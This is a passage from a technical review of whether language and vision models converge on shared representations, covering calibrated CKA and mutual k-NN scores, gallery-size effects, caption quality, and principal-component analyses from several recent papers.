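A small $\sigma$ makes the score depend only on very close inputs. At $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and most pairings were indistinguishable from chance. At larger $\sigma$, agreement was significant, but its growth with model size flattened after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

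The result at $\sigma=0.1$ is weak evidence for this. Two inputs at a distance of 1 get a similarity of $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. If few inputs are much closer than that, the score has almost no distances to compare and would be at chance level whether or not the models agreed.

You and colleagues ran a better test. They kept the neighbours that two models shared and gave each one partial credit according to how well the models agreed on its distance, after putting distances on a common scale:

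$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A-\ln D_B|}{t}\right)$$

Alignment stayed at 85.6% of its original level with the lenient setting $t=1$, but fell to 39.2% at $t=0.1$ and 5.8% at $t=0.01$. If every distance were off by 10%, the credit at these settings would be 91%, 39% and 0.007%. The models' distances therefore roughly agree, at least for the neighbours they share, although rough agreement is easy to get in spaces where most distances are similar. Alignment also rose less with model size as the rule tightened, which is more informative than the lower scores because any stricter rule lowers the score.

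Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods may set different distance scales while keeping neighbours in the same order. If so, a single increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairings and found that they typically explained only 0.04% to 0.12% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs they place far apart, not only in the scale of their distances.

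You and colleagues also questioned whether agreement is confined to local neighbourhoods. For a global score that ignores distances, they built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and across the 204 pairings it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual k-NN. They concluded that global structure converges too.

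The spanning tree is a partly local measure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by a vision model and a language model, so most of the spanning-tree result repeats the neighbour result. The trees' other links, which connect separate clusters, overlapped more than chance would predict, but no trend with model size has been established.

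### The CKA trend at fixed layers

A more serious objection to the calibration is that its threshold comes from the pair of layers with the highest chance score, while the real score may come from a different pair.

This happened in BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of the BLOOM language models. Shi and colleagues found that the best CKA score against vision models usually came from the last tenth of the language model's layers, while the highest chance score usually came from the first two layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the best score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, which cancelled the gain. But the threshold for the layers that produced the best score stayed between 0.107 and 0.121.

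Comparing a late layer's score with an early layer's baseline is a valid way to test whether two models share anything, but it doesn't measure well whether they share more as they get larger. Shi and colleagues therefore also calibrated CKA at layers chosen in advance. The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA within each family, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
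|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrated CKA rises with model size in all four families when the layers compared are fixed. When the best pair of layers is used instead, the trend disappears or reverses in BLOOMZ and LLaMA, weakens in OpenLLaMA and remains in Pythia.

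A mismatch between layers can't explain all of the results. In LLaMA, the best score and the highest chance score both came from late layers. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the upward trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend within either family to be statistically significant.

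Preprocessing can also change the trend. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first step, the calibrated trend in BLOOMZ's middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual k-NN. This is one model family at one depth, but it is evidence against treating neighbour overlap as the safe metric.

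Shi and colleagues also repeated the pooled analysis, with 187 pairings from a somewhat different set of models. Calibration lowered the correlation with language-model rank from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for mutual k-NN, but the difference between these changes was consistent with zero. The results for unbiased CKA are the hardest to reconcile. Its average chance score is zero at every pair of layers, so calibration should barely affect its trend. The correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.36 in the newer analysis, but Gröger and colleagues had found a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The reason for the discrepancy is still unknown.

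The case against growing global similarity is therefore much weaker than it looked in the 2026 re-analysis. The width artefact is real, and raw CKA scores for models of different sizes shouldn't be compared without correcting for it. Whether a trend remains after the correction depends on the layers, the model family and the preprocessing.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and kinds of input, converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations among things, as opposed to Plato's ideal forms.

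They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. If two models arrange all inputs identically, they must also agree on every input's neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa. This implication holds only for perfect agreement, so a high CKA score doesn't guarantee a high mutual k-NN score. In the earlier example of two models that sort inputs into the same 16 groups and agree on nothing else, CKA would be close to 1 if the groups were far apart, but mutual k-NN would be only 0.16.

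The hypothesis that local neighbourhoods converge has good support. Neighbour overlap between language and vision models is well above chance and rises with language ability, and neither width nor the search over layers explains the rise. Gröger and colleagues are careful not to assert the other half of the hypothesis, that overall layout does not converge. They note that similarity has no ground-truth scale, and they allow on their project page that global convergence might appear in larger or differently constructed settings. EPFL's announcement of the work, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), goes further and suggests that AI systems do not converge toward a single universal representation.

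The statistical guarantee also requires the inputs to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to account for those groups. Calibration can't compensate for an unrepresentative choice of models or test inputs.

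## Repeating the test with millions of images and newer language models

Neighbour overlap between language and vision models barely changed after null calibration, but the scores came from galleries of about a thousand inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images, and most of the overlap disappeared. They also found that newer language models no longer follow the 2024 trend on reasoning tests. Herbst and colleagues later replied that the trend does hold for newer models if the captions are good enough. Their reply went back to the small gallery, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile.

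### Why a larger gallery makes a finer test

To find an input's ten nearest neighbours, a model has to pick out roughly the closest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 inputs, but only the closest 0.00007% of a gallery of 15 million.

As a rough guide to how much harder this is, suppose a model sorts inputs by yes-or-no features that each split the gallery in half. Narrowing $n$ inputs down to $k$ then takes

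$$\log_2\frac{n}{k}$$

features, which is 6.7 for the small gallery and 20.5 for the large one. Each doubling of the gallery requires two models to share one more feature if they are to choose the same ten neighbours.

In a small gallery, an item's nearest neighbour is often not very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a picture captioned as a lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog, a Dutch island. Among 1,024 captions, the ten closest to this one in the language model's representation include a Welsh beach, an Alpine peak and a street in Vienna. Among a million, they include a beach on the same island and several other lighthouses. As the gallery grew, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for images and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions.

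Two models can therefore agree in a small gallery because it contains no better match for either, but they may disagree once a larger gallery offers better matches. For a photograph of the back of a 2004 Volvo S80, the language model's nearest caption in the million-image gallery describes the front of the same model of car, photographed in the same town. A vision model's nearest image might instead show a different car from behind. Both matches are reasonable, but they count as a disagreement.

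### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries and added more and more candidates, up to a million from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They removed duplicates first, since two copies of a picture would be neighbours in any model. They used DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

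With ten neighbours, mutual k-NN fell from 0.135 in the gallery of 1,024 to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million, where the two models shared about one neighbour for every twelve queries. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when $k$ grew in proportion to the gallery, at $n/100$, the score stayed about the same.

The test might be too hard for any two models. To check this, Koepke and colleagues tested whether models that take the same type of input agreed on the single nearest neighbour. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons are rather generous, since two sizes of one model share a design and a training method. In a fairer comparison, DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model agreed less, but their score no more than halved as the gallery grew, while the language–vision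 score fell about fiftyfold.

The fall doesn't seem to come from the choice of models or layers either. It appeared with larger versions of both models, with CLIP in place of DINOv2, and with Gemma and Mistral in place of OpenLLaMA. Searching again for the best pair of layers at each gallery size made little difference. Video and audio models showed the same fall when compared with a language model, in galleries of up to 100,000 clips.

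Koepke and colleagues conclude that only broad agreement about categories remains, and the stable score at $k=n/100$ fits this well. The two models in the earlier example, which share only 16 equal groups, would score about 0.16 at any gallery size if $k$ is 1% of the gallery.

With $k$ fixed at ten, though, those two models would score only about 0.00001 among 15 million images. The measured score of 0.008 is several hundred times higher, so broad groups alone can't explain it. Some of the difference is an artefact, because most of the matches left in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that the filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. It would be useful to know the score without them.

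### The right class but a different picture

Low overlap could mean that the models find poor neighbours, or that they find good but different ones. The first version of *Back into Plato's Cave* separated these possibilities using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. It used one image from each class as a query. Google's Gemini described each picture in an average of 981 words for the language model to read.

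With 49 other images per class in the gallery, DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA's 58.0%, but the two models had the same nearest image only about 11% of the time. With a single image per class, agreement rose to 23.1%, though some of these agreements were shared mistakes, such as matching a bookstore with a library.

This is good evidence that the models are individually competent and still disagree. However, 11% is more agreement than we would expect if they shared only the class. If both models were right 46.1% of the time, always on the same queries, and each then picked at random among the 49 images, they would agree on less than 1% of queries. The models must therefore share some detail within classes, or often confuse the same classes.

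A later analysis by Koepke and colleagues also suggests some agreement within classes. They used RSA to compare how models order the distances between images of the same class. Agreement between language and vision models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, a larger share than for distances across the whole collection. So the models roughly agree on which images within a class are alike, but rarely closely enough to pick the same one.

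### Language ability in the large gallery

Koepke and colleagues found, as Huh and colleagues had, that alignment rose with language ability when they used ten neighbours in the gallery of 1,024. When they used ten neighbours among a million images, the trend disappeared and all the language models scored close to zero. The trend returned when they raised the number of neighbours, $k$, to $n/100$, or 10,000.

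The return of the trend is the more informative half of this result because it shows that the broad neighbourhoods in better language models match those in vision models more closely, even in a large and varied collection. The original finding was therefore not a fluke of the 1,024 images it used.

The disappearance is harder to interpret because every score is close to zero, which leaves little room for models to differ. At a score of 0.008, for example, 1,024 queries produce only about 80 shared neighbours, many of which are near-duplicates. The test could easily miss a small but real improvement in fine agreement. Still, this experiment doesn't support the claim that fine agreement grows with language ability.

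### Several captions for one image

The 2024 comparison paired each image with one caption. Koepke and colleagues tested how mutual k-NN changes when several captions fit one image or several images fit one caption. They used one dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each real image.

The score with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the number of images per prompt increased, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as the number of captions per image increased. It also fell, though less sharply, for Wikipedia pictures that naturally have several captions and for captions that go with several pictures.

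The metric itself causes most of this fall. Each image has 11 siblings made from the same prompt, and these can fill all ten places in the vision model's list of nearest neighbors. The language model's list can't include any of them, because they share the query's caption, so it contains only items from other prompts. Two models that represented the content identically would then score zero. CKA and RSA hardly changed as images and captions were added. With 12 images per prompt, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The score was also stable in a modified version of mutual k-NN that includes every item within a fixed distance and counts siblings as one.

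Extra captions can even raise measured agreement if they are pooled instead of competing with one another. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) took 1,000 photographs with five human captions each and averaged a language model's representations of a growing number of captions per photograph. They measured alignment with a vision model by fitting a linear regression from one model's representations to the other's and checking its predictions on held-out items. Alignment rose with each added caption. When they added paraphrases to reach 15 captions, predictions of the language model's representations from the vision model's improved until about ten captions and then levelled off. Averaging several generated images for one caption also helped, but averaging brought no benefit when they shuffled the pairing of images and captions.

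This is probably because each caption mentions some things and omits others, and averaging them cancels out the quirks of each one's wording. Some of the mismatch between a language model and a vision model therefore comes from the particular caption paired with the picture.

The same problem could affect the large-gallery experiment. Many of the million Wikipedia images would have nearly identical short captions. If the captions for two similar town halls leave out what distinguishes them, a language model can't tell the pictures apart, but two vision models can. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Gemini write new captions for the million images, averaging 478 words. The scores were higher throughout but still fell as the gallery grew. Poor captions therefore explain part of the low agreement but probably not the fall.

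Koepke and colleagues also tested longer captions on the small gallery of 1,024 Wikipedia images. RSA between language and vision models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the new captions got longer, and stopped rising at about 250 words. Language models that read the same captions agreed with each other at 0.92 to 0.99. They take this to mean that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not from missing information. I think that is plausible but not certain, because the later words of a machine-written description may add little that a vision model relies on.

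### Fifty-five language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to alignment with DINOv2 for the 19 language models in the original study, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 others, including models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. This check used the original 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so its results don't reflect a change in gallery size.

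They scored the predictions with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a recent model's alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the recent models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than simply guessing the average for every model.

The table gives the results, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. Wikitext measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. ARC tests science questions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and LogiQA2 tests logical reasoning. The last two columns come from a slightly larger set of recent models, divided into 25 that had only the initial training on text and 20 that were trained further, for example to follow instructions.

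| Benchmark | Original 19 models | 36 recent models | Recent, initial training only | Recent, further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are close to what language models learn to do in their initial training. On the four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line failed, and alignment seemed to level off as models improved. (The first version of the work reported even lower values, from −8.6 to −3.7.)

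If the recent models all have similar alignment, even modest errors produce a very negative $R^2$, because $R^2$ compares the errors with the spread among those models. A value of −1.75 means that the line's typical error was about 1.7 times that spread. The line clearly failed to predict the recent models' alignment, but this doesn't mean that alignment fell. The last two columns are also hard to compare with the third, because alignment may vary less within each subset than across the whole set. The positive results for HellaSwag and Wikitext are fragile, because they turn negative in both subsets.

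The levelling-off seen with mutual k-NN also appears with calibrated RSA and CKA. With both measures, the trend line from the original 19 models didn't fit the newer models on any of the six benchmarks. The CKA result means little because the original trend was weak, but the original RSA trend was fairly strong on HellaSwag and Wikitext.

At least two explanations would leave the capacity argument intact. DINOv2 may have set the limit, since it stayed the same while the language models improved. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which counts against this somewhat, but Koepke and colleagues leave scaling the vision and language models together to later work. The captions may also have set the limit. When language models from different families read the original short Wikipedia captions, the RSA between them was only 0.75 in one comparison, well below what they reached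 with Gemini's captions. If the captions are too poor for two language models to agree, a better language model may have little more to extract from them.

### The reply with better captions

Herbst and colleagues tested the caption explanation directly. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captioned images. For each set, they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, and correlated alignment with benchmark scores.

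The correlations mentioned earlier, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on the detailed human-written captions in the DOCCI dataset, were with MMLU scores. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, the correlation with MMLU was 0.26 and not statistically significant. On DOCCI, the correlation with ARC scores was 0.73, and calibration changed neither of the DOCCI figures. GSM8K remained the exception, with no significant correlation.

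Caption length alone can't explain the difference, because the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative for the trend to appear. That seems reasonable, but the datasets also contain different images, and removing most of the detail from the DOCCI captions had little effect on the trend. The images could therefore explain some of the difference.

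The contrast is also uncertain. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66, and just above 0 to about 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46. These intervals overlap heavily, and the real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family are not fully independent.

Data with better captions also raised alignment. On DOCCI and on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with short human captions, the best pairings of a vision model with a separate language model scored above 0.3. That is more than half the score of about 0.5 for two models that take the same type of input. On the Wikipedia captions, the best score between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was only 0.143, less than a third of the same-input score.

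For comparison, Herbst and colleagues also scored models trained on images and text together. CLIP scored 0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI, and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, scored lower on both. DINOv2 or DINOv3 paired with a strong text-embedding model scored higher than either, even though the two models in each pair had been trained separately. The highest scores, 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI, came from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a much more recent model trained on both images and text. CLIP's design and training make its low scores less surprising. Its text encoder can read only 77 tokens at a time, so long DOCCI captions had to be entered in separate pieces. Its training rewards matching each picture to its own caption, which doesn't require the image and text encoders to agree on which other items are neighbours.

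### Reconciling the two results

The 21 models Herbst and colleagues tested included old and fairly weak ones, such as BLOOMZ, alongside recent ones. If alignment rises steeply among the weak models and then flattens, the correlation across all 21 is still positive, but a line fitted to the older models overestimates alignment in the newer ones. The two groups asked different questions. A direct test would fit the line to older models on DOCCI and check whether it predicts alignment in the newer ones.

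The old and new results also agree on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The earlier trend line fit it worst, and the new analysis found no correlation with it. Herbst and colleagues suggest that school mathematics depends less on knowledge that pictures and text share. Models can presumably get much better at arithmetic without changing how they arrange descriptions of dogs and kitchens. If so, alignment with vision should correlate with some abilities but not others, which is a narrower claim than that better models converge in general.

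The reply does not challenge the earlier result on fine detail, because it varied the number of neighbours and reduced the gallery below 1,024 but never enlarged it. Its finest setting, one neighbour among 1,024 inputs, is about 0.1% of the gallery. Ten neighbours among a million is 0.001%, a hundred times finer. Better captions restored a trend in the small gallery, but Gemini's long captions did not prevent the fall in the large one. It remains untested whether the trend with language ability would return among a million images if the captions were as good as DOCCI's.

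### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

The Aristotelian hypothesis, which holds that models converge on local neighbourhood relationships, needs the same qualification. Gröger and colleagues based it on each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. This measure is more local than CKA, but ten inputs are about 1% of the collection, which is still a broad neighbourhood when the collection is varied. In ImageNet, 1% of the images is equivalent to ten whole classes.

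Calibration corrects only for chance overlap. It doesn't narrow the neighbourhoods being compared or test whether the models would still agree if the gallery contained closer neighbours. Koepke and colleagues applied the same calibration at each gallery size, and scores based on a fixed number of neighbours still fell as the gallery grew, just as they had without calibration. In a gallery of a million images, the neighbourhoods that language and vision models increasingly share contain about 10,000 images each.

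## Whether agreement is confined to the strongest directions

If language and vision models share only broad neighbourhoods, they may have little in common beyond a few dominant directions, as in the earlier invented example with ten shared directions out of 1,000. An ImageNet experiment seems to confirm this, because agreement was highest when only three directions from each model were kept. But in other experiments the number was nearer a hundred, and one found strong agreement along directions that carry very little variance. Showing that the remaining directions are unique to each model is also harder than it looks.

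### Three modes on ImageNet

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a model's activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are called principal components or eigenmodes. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five from each class, each with a caption of about 500 words. For each value of $j$, they rebuilt the DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA representations from the top $j$ modes alone and computed RSA between the two.

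RSA peaked at 0.75 with three modes and fell to 0.55 when all modes were included. CKA also peaked at three modes but then fell by only 0.01. The top three modes accounted for 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, so most of the variance was in the modes that lowered RSA. Those modes barely affected CKA, because its weighting by variance gave the top three 80% of the total weight.

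Cross-modal CKA reached 83–92% of the same-modality ceiling, the score that two good vision models reach with each other, while cross-modal RSA reached only 51–58%. The RSA percentage depends on which vision models set the ceiling. Two models from one family have an RSA of about 0.95, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 have an RSA of about 0.82. A cross-modal RSA of 0.55 is therefore 58% of the first ceiling but 67% of the second.

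Much of the disagreement comes from individual pictures. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the pictures in each class into a single point, the drop after the peak was only 0.05–0.08 across twelve language models, compared with 0.10–0.25 for individual pictures. With five pictures per class, fewer than one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same class, so the larger drop must come mainly from how a picture's peculiarities change its distance to pictures in other classes. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the models agree moderately well on distances within a class.

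### How much the other modes share

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining modes carry real structure that the other model never matches. Both parts of this conclusion need checking.

As evidence that the structure is real, the paper compares the distances in each truncated representation with those in the same model's full representation. The two sets of distances had a correlation of about 0.7 with three modes, and it rose as modes were added. But the correlation must reach 1 once every mode is included, even if the added modes contain only random numbers, so this comparison can't rule out noise.

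Their comparisons within one modality are much better evidence. RSA between two vision models fell by only 0.02 after its peak, and RSA between two language models by 0.003. Noise particular to each model would have lowered these scores too, so the weaker modes hold something that models of the same input type share. Some of what the language models share, such as the wording Gemini happened to choose for a caption, may still be useless for comparison with vision.

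The claim that the other modality never matches these modes is too strong. At three modes, the correlations between truncated and full distances were 0.71 in one model and 0.69 in the other. Suppose that whatever the top three modes leave unexplained in one model's distances had no relation to anything in the other model. Agreement between the full representations would then be

$$0.75\times0.71\times0.69\approx0.37$$

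The measured value was 0.55, which implies some agreement beyond the top three modes. This calculation is rough because cosine distance also rescales each truncated vector. RSA can fall even when the added modes are partly shared, if they agree less well than the modes already included. Agreement is most concentrated at the peak of three modes, but the shared subspace can extend well past it.

### A hundred dimensions on Wikipedia pictures

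Herbst and colleagues ran a similar test using mutual k-NN with ten neighbours on the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They applied PCA separately to every layer of DINOv2 and of several language models. When they kept enough components to retain 40% of the variance, alignment stayed the same or improved slightly for most models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Alignment collapsed under far stronger compression.

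The difference between three dimensions and a hundred probably comes partly from the metric. RSA mainly reflects the coarse layout of the inputs, and a few directions can separate animals from vehicles and indoor scenes from landscapes. Two models need to share more detail to pick the same ten neighbours out of 1,024. Three continuous modes carry more information than three yes-or-no features, but the models would have to agree on them quite precisely to do this.

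The datasets also differ. ImageNet contains photographs sorted into object classes, which may produce a few very strong modes, whereas the Wikipedia images are mixed and have short captions. On DOCCI, which has detailed human-written captions, Herbst and colleagues had to keep a larger share of the variance, but 100 dimensions of the language representation were again nearly enough. Computing mutual k-NN on the ImageNet truncations would separate the effect of the metric from that of the data.

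The results are closer in variance than the dimension counts suggest, since three modes accounted for about 30% of the variance on ImageNet and the Wikipedia alignment persisted at 40%. Comparing 100 dimensions with several thousand also overstates the difference, because 1,024 inputs can vary along at most 1,023 directions.

Herbst and colleagues suggest that the discarded directions mainly hold noise or information specific to one modality. Their result fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if the weak directions were shared, because weak directions hardly affect which inputs are nearest, as in the invented example with ten shared directions. The experiment shows that about 100 dimensions are enough for the score, but it doesn't show what the other dimensions have in common.

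### Near and distant sentences

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) kept the full representations instead of removing directions by truncation, and varied which pairs of inputs they included in the comparison. This is related to truncation because inputs that lie close together already have similar values along the strongest directions, and weaker directions help to tell them apart.

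Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, ranks all the pairwise distances in each model once. It then correlates the two lists of ranks, giving each pair of inputs a weight $W_{ij}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\right)\left(\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2\right)}}$$

Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the pair's ranks in the two models, minus their weighted averages. Equal weights give ordinary RSA. In the simpler version, a pair has weight 1 if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise.

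Wu and Khosla applied this to 16 language-model checkpoints: eight encoders such as BERT, two versions of GPT-2 and six newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. They sampled 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections and took every representation from the penultimate layer. The average score was about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 50 sentences (0.5% of each sample) and about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20%. Ordinary RSA gave an average of about 0.53.

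These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the simpler weighting pushes the score of unrelated models below zero. Suppose distances in models A and B are unrelated. When neighbourhoods are small, half of the selected pairs are close in A and at any distance in B, and the other half are close in B and at any distance in A. A pair that is far apart in one model is then almost certainly close in the other, which produces a correlation of about −0.6. With neighbourhoods of 20%, the chance score is still around −0.5. One of Wu and Khosla's simulations gave a local score of −0.16 for two models that shared the positions of groups but arranged the items within each group differently. A score of 0.10 among the nearest pairs therefore reflects considerably more agreement than it would if unrelated models scored zero.

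Their other weighting avoids this bias:

$$W_{ij}=\sqrt{e^{-D^A_{ij}/\tau}\,e^{-D^B_{ij}/\tau}}$$

$D^A_{ij}$ and $D^B_{ij}$ are the distances in the two models, and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to close pairs. The weight is a product of one factor for each model, so two unrelated models still score zero on average. Agreement again rose as the comparison widened from close pairs to the whole collection, approaching ordinary RSA at $\tau\approx0.1$. Agreement therefore does seem to be lower among close pairs, but the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 is a poor measure of how much lower. Close pairs also differ little in distance, so small changes can reorder them.

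Models can also agree about finer distinctions, at least among sentences that are similar in meaning. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences with the same meaning but different wording. RSA within these groups averaged 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 for a varied set of sentences. It was 0.33 within groups that shared a grammatical form but differed in content.

RSA was still 0.31 for shuffled lists of invented words, which suggests that some of the overall agreement comes from properties such as spelling or length rather than meaning.

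This study compares near and distant pairs within the same pairs of models. Wu and Khosla point out that it doesn't test whether either kind of agreement grows with model size. It also shows that two language models can disagree about as much as a language model and a vision model do in the ImageNet experiment, at least when the layer is fixed and the panel is varied.

### Predicting one network's components from another

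Truncation also says little about individual directions, because each score covers a whole subspace. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored principal components of vision networks one at a time. They found components from 72,128 photographs, then measured how well another network could predict each component's values on 872 different photographs. The prediction was a linear combination of activations from all the sampled layers of the other network, fitted with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. For a component $d$,

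$$\text{universality}_d=\operatorname{median}_m\, r_{d,m}$$

where $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between the component's actual values and the values predicted from network $m$ on held-out images.

Chen and Bonner scored more than 200,000 components in four sets of networks on how well each could be predicted from the other networks. The first three sets each varied one factor: 20 networks had different random starts, 19 had different architectures and nine had different training tasks. The fourth set contained 20 untrained networks. In every trained set, scores ranged from about 0 to 1, but most components scored near 0 and only a small minority were highly predictable.

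The predictable components mostly had high variance. This fits an earlier observation in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) that the leading components of different vision models correspond roughly one to one and in the same order. But some of the ten strongest components in Chen and Bonner's networks were no more universal than components ranked much lower.

The universal components also accounted for most of the networks' measured similarity to the human brain. Reducing each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions left its RSA score with visual cortex about the same or slightly higher. A reasonably high similarity score can therefore depend on fewer than ten of a network's many hundreds of dimensions.

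What these components represent depends on training. The 100 most universal dimensions in a late layer of the networks with different tasks had an RSA of 0.37 with representations of the images' captions, against 0.00 for the 100 least universal. Untrained networks had universal dimensions too, but these reflected things like broad gradients of brightness and had an RSA of only 0.05 with the captions. (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) likewise finds that shared dimensions are more conceptual than model-specific ones.)

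Of the experiments so far, Chen and Bonner's comes closest to measuring the fraction of directions that models share, and it supports the view that most are not shared. The fraction is low partly because they kept every component they could compute, including those with almost no variance, and counted each the same as the strongest.

The regression can combine and rescale the other network's activations, so a different choice of axes can't by itself make a component look unique to one network. The pattern also held with unpenalized regression and with a simpler method that matched each component to a single activation. But each regression used predictors from many layers at once and had only about 700 training images, so a weak component could score near zero because there was too little data to find its counterpart.

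### Weak directions that are shared

Medical scans are a clear case where the shared directions are not the dominant ones. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of chest CT scans with language models that processed the corresponding radiology reports. Neither model in a pair had learned from scans and reports together. The best-matched direction in the scan representations had a correlation of 0.87 with its counterpart in the report representations. Yet all the shared directions together accounted for only 0.5–10.5% of the variance in the scan representations, depending on the models. CKA was correspondingly low, at 0.01–0.09, compared with 0.21–0.57 on everyday photographs from COCO.

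Sun and colleagues then changed the variance of the shared directions while barely changing their correlations. They used a method that tries to match scans to reports using only the distances within each set, without any correct pairs to learn from. On the original scans, it did no better than chance. After they made the shared directions eight times larger and corrected any that came out reversed, the average proportion of reports ranked closer than the correct one fell from 0.50 to 0.32. On COCO, where the method had worked, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter of their size raised that proportion from 0.29 to 0.49, or about chance. Shrinking random directions with the same total variance raised it only to 0.40.

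This is strong evidence that models can agree substantially even when their similarity score is low. Sun and colleagues also used the shared directions to predict medical findings. With only 200 scan–report pairs to fit a linear map between the models, they did slightly better than CT-CLIP, a model trained on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients.

The scans don't show that the very weakest directions are shared, though. Sun and colleagues searched only the 64 strongest components of each representation, so the shared directions they found were weak compared with the whole representation but not among its weakest.

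### Noise, sample size and different organisation

Weak directions could disagree simply because each model learned them badly. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of simple linear networks that learned the same underlying rule from separate noisy datasets. In their formula, the error in what a network learns about an input direction grows as that direction's variance shrinks. If $\lambda$ is the direction's total squared variation in the training data, $\sigma_w^2$ the strength of the true rule and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the noise, the two networks' weights along it correlate at

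$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2/\lambda}$$

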